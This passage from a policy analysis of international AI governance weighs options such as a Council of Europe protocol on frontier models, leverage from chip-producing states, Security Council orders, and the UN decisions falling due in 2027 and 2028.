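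States could also start from the Council of Europe's convention. The EU ratified it in May 2026, 20 months after signing, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database. The convention's parties could negotiate a protocol on frontier models that covers research and development, most of which is now exempt. They would then have common rules for their own companies and more leverage in bargaining with foreign ones.

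A small group of states has the most leverage if it includes the countries that AI developers depend on. These include the Netherlands, which makes chip-printing machines, South Korea, which makes much of the specialised memory, and Taiwan, which manufactures most of the leading AI chips. But Taiwan is not a UN member. The World Trade Organization, which is outside the UN, admitted it in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and an AI treaty could do the same. China accepted that arrangement for trade but might well refuse it in an organisation that restricted chips, and would probably resist if the organisation then tried to join the UN system. Including Taiwan would strengthen the treaty but could therefore keep it outside the UN.

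### An order from the Security Council

The Council can move much faster than treaty negotiators. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it unanimously ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime and set up a committee to monitor compliance. The Council can also impose inspections. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, it required the Iraqi government to admit inspectors to any site they chose. The inspectors destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons.

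The Iraqi case is a poor model for overseeing developers in California or Hangzhou, because Iraq had lost a war and, unlike the United States and China, had no veto. Article 27 of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on measures under Chapter VII. The United States could therefore veto an order against an American developer. It could also let the order pass by abstaining, since the Council does not treat an abstention as a veto.

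An order that applied to all countries equally would have a better chance. After a serious accident, for instance, the Council could require every state to make developers report intrusions and protect model weights against theft. Each government would enforce these duties at home, as it does under the 2004 resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. The order would bind the United States and China without requiring them to let inspectors into their laboratories.

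Some governments would object that 15 states should not write laws for 193, as several did in 2004. The objection has merit, particularly for rules meant to last decades. An order that expired when a treaty took effect would partly answer it. If a permanent member vetoed the order, the General Assembly could recommend similar measures under a procedure it adopted in 1950, but states would not have to carry them out.

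### What falls due in 2027 and 2028

| When | What falls due | What it can lawfully decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | A new Secretary-General takes office | Can propose bodies and convene experts, but cannot create a mandate |
| 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, New York | Nothing binding. Its co-chairs write a summary |
| 2027, before the review | Consultations on common understandings | Governments can agree on priorities, without legal force |
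| 23 November 2027 | Guterres's one-year target for a framework on AI risks | Nothing, since states have not adopted the target |
| September 2027 to September 2028 | The Assembly's 82nd session, including the review of the Compact | Can renew, widen or end the Panel and the Dialogue, create a new body or open treaty talks |

The New York Dialogue will take place alongside a UN forum on science and technology that usually meets in May. The consultations matter more than the two days of meetings because they are the only part of the process meant to produce agreement among governments. Resolution 79/325 limits the consultations to priorities for AI governance. If governments agreed that incident reporting was a priority, they could use the review to request an incident register. If the consultations failed, a group of states could still propose the register, but they would have to win a vote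 without that preparation.

Guterres's successor will inherit this calendar. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of Secretary-General is critical for AI governance. They list four initiatives that Guterres announced at the first Dialogue and that his successor will have to carry forward: a child safety pledge, a capacity-building network, a global fund for AI, and a scheme for disclosing AI's environmental effects. None of these initiatives concerns access to frontier models.

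The Secretary-General has some influence over what states consider. In 2027 the new Secretary-General will present a budget for 2028 and could ask for regular funding for the Panel, which the Assembly would have to approve. Article 99 of the Charter also allows the Secretary-General to bring any possible threat to international peace before the Security Council. Guterres used it over Gaza in December 2023, and the United States vetoed the resulting draft resolution two days later. A Secretary-General can force governments to discuss a dangerous AI system but cannot make them act. The permanent members can also veto candidates for the job, so whoever gets it must be acceptable to both the United States and China.

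The review could also end without a decision on the two bodies. Resolution 79/325 has no provision that would close them in that case. But according to the United Nations, the terms of the Panel's 40 members end on 11 February 2029, and the Assembly would have to appoint their successors. The United States could again call for a vote and lose it.
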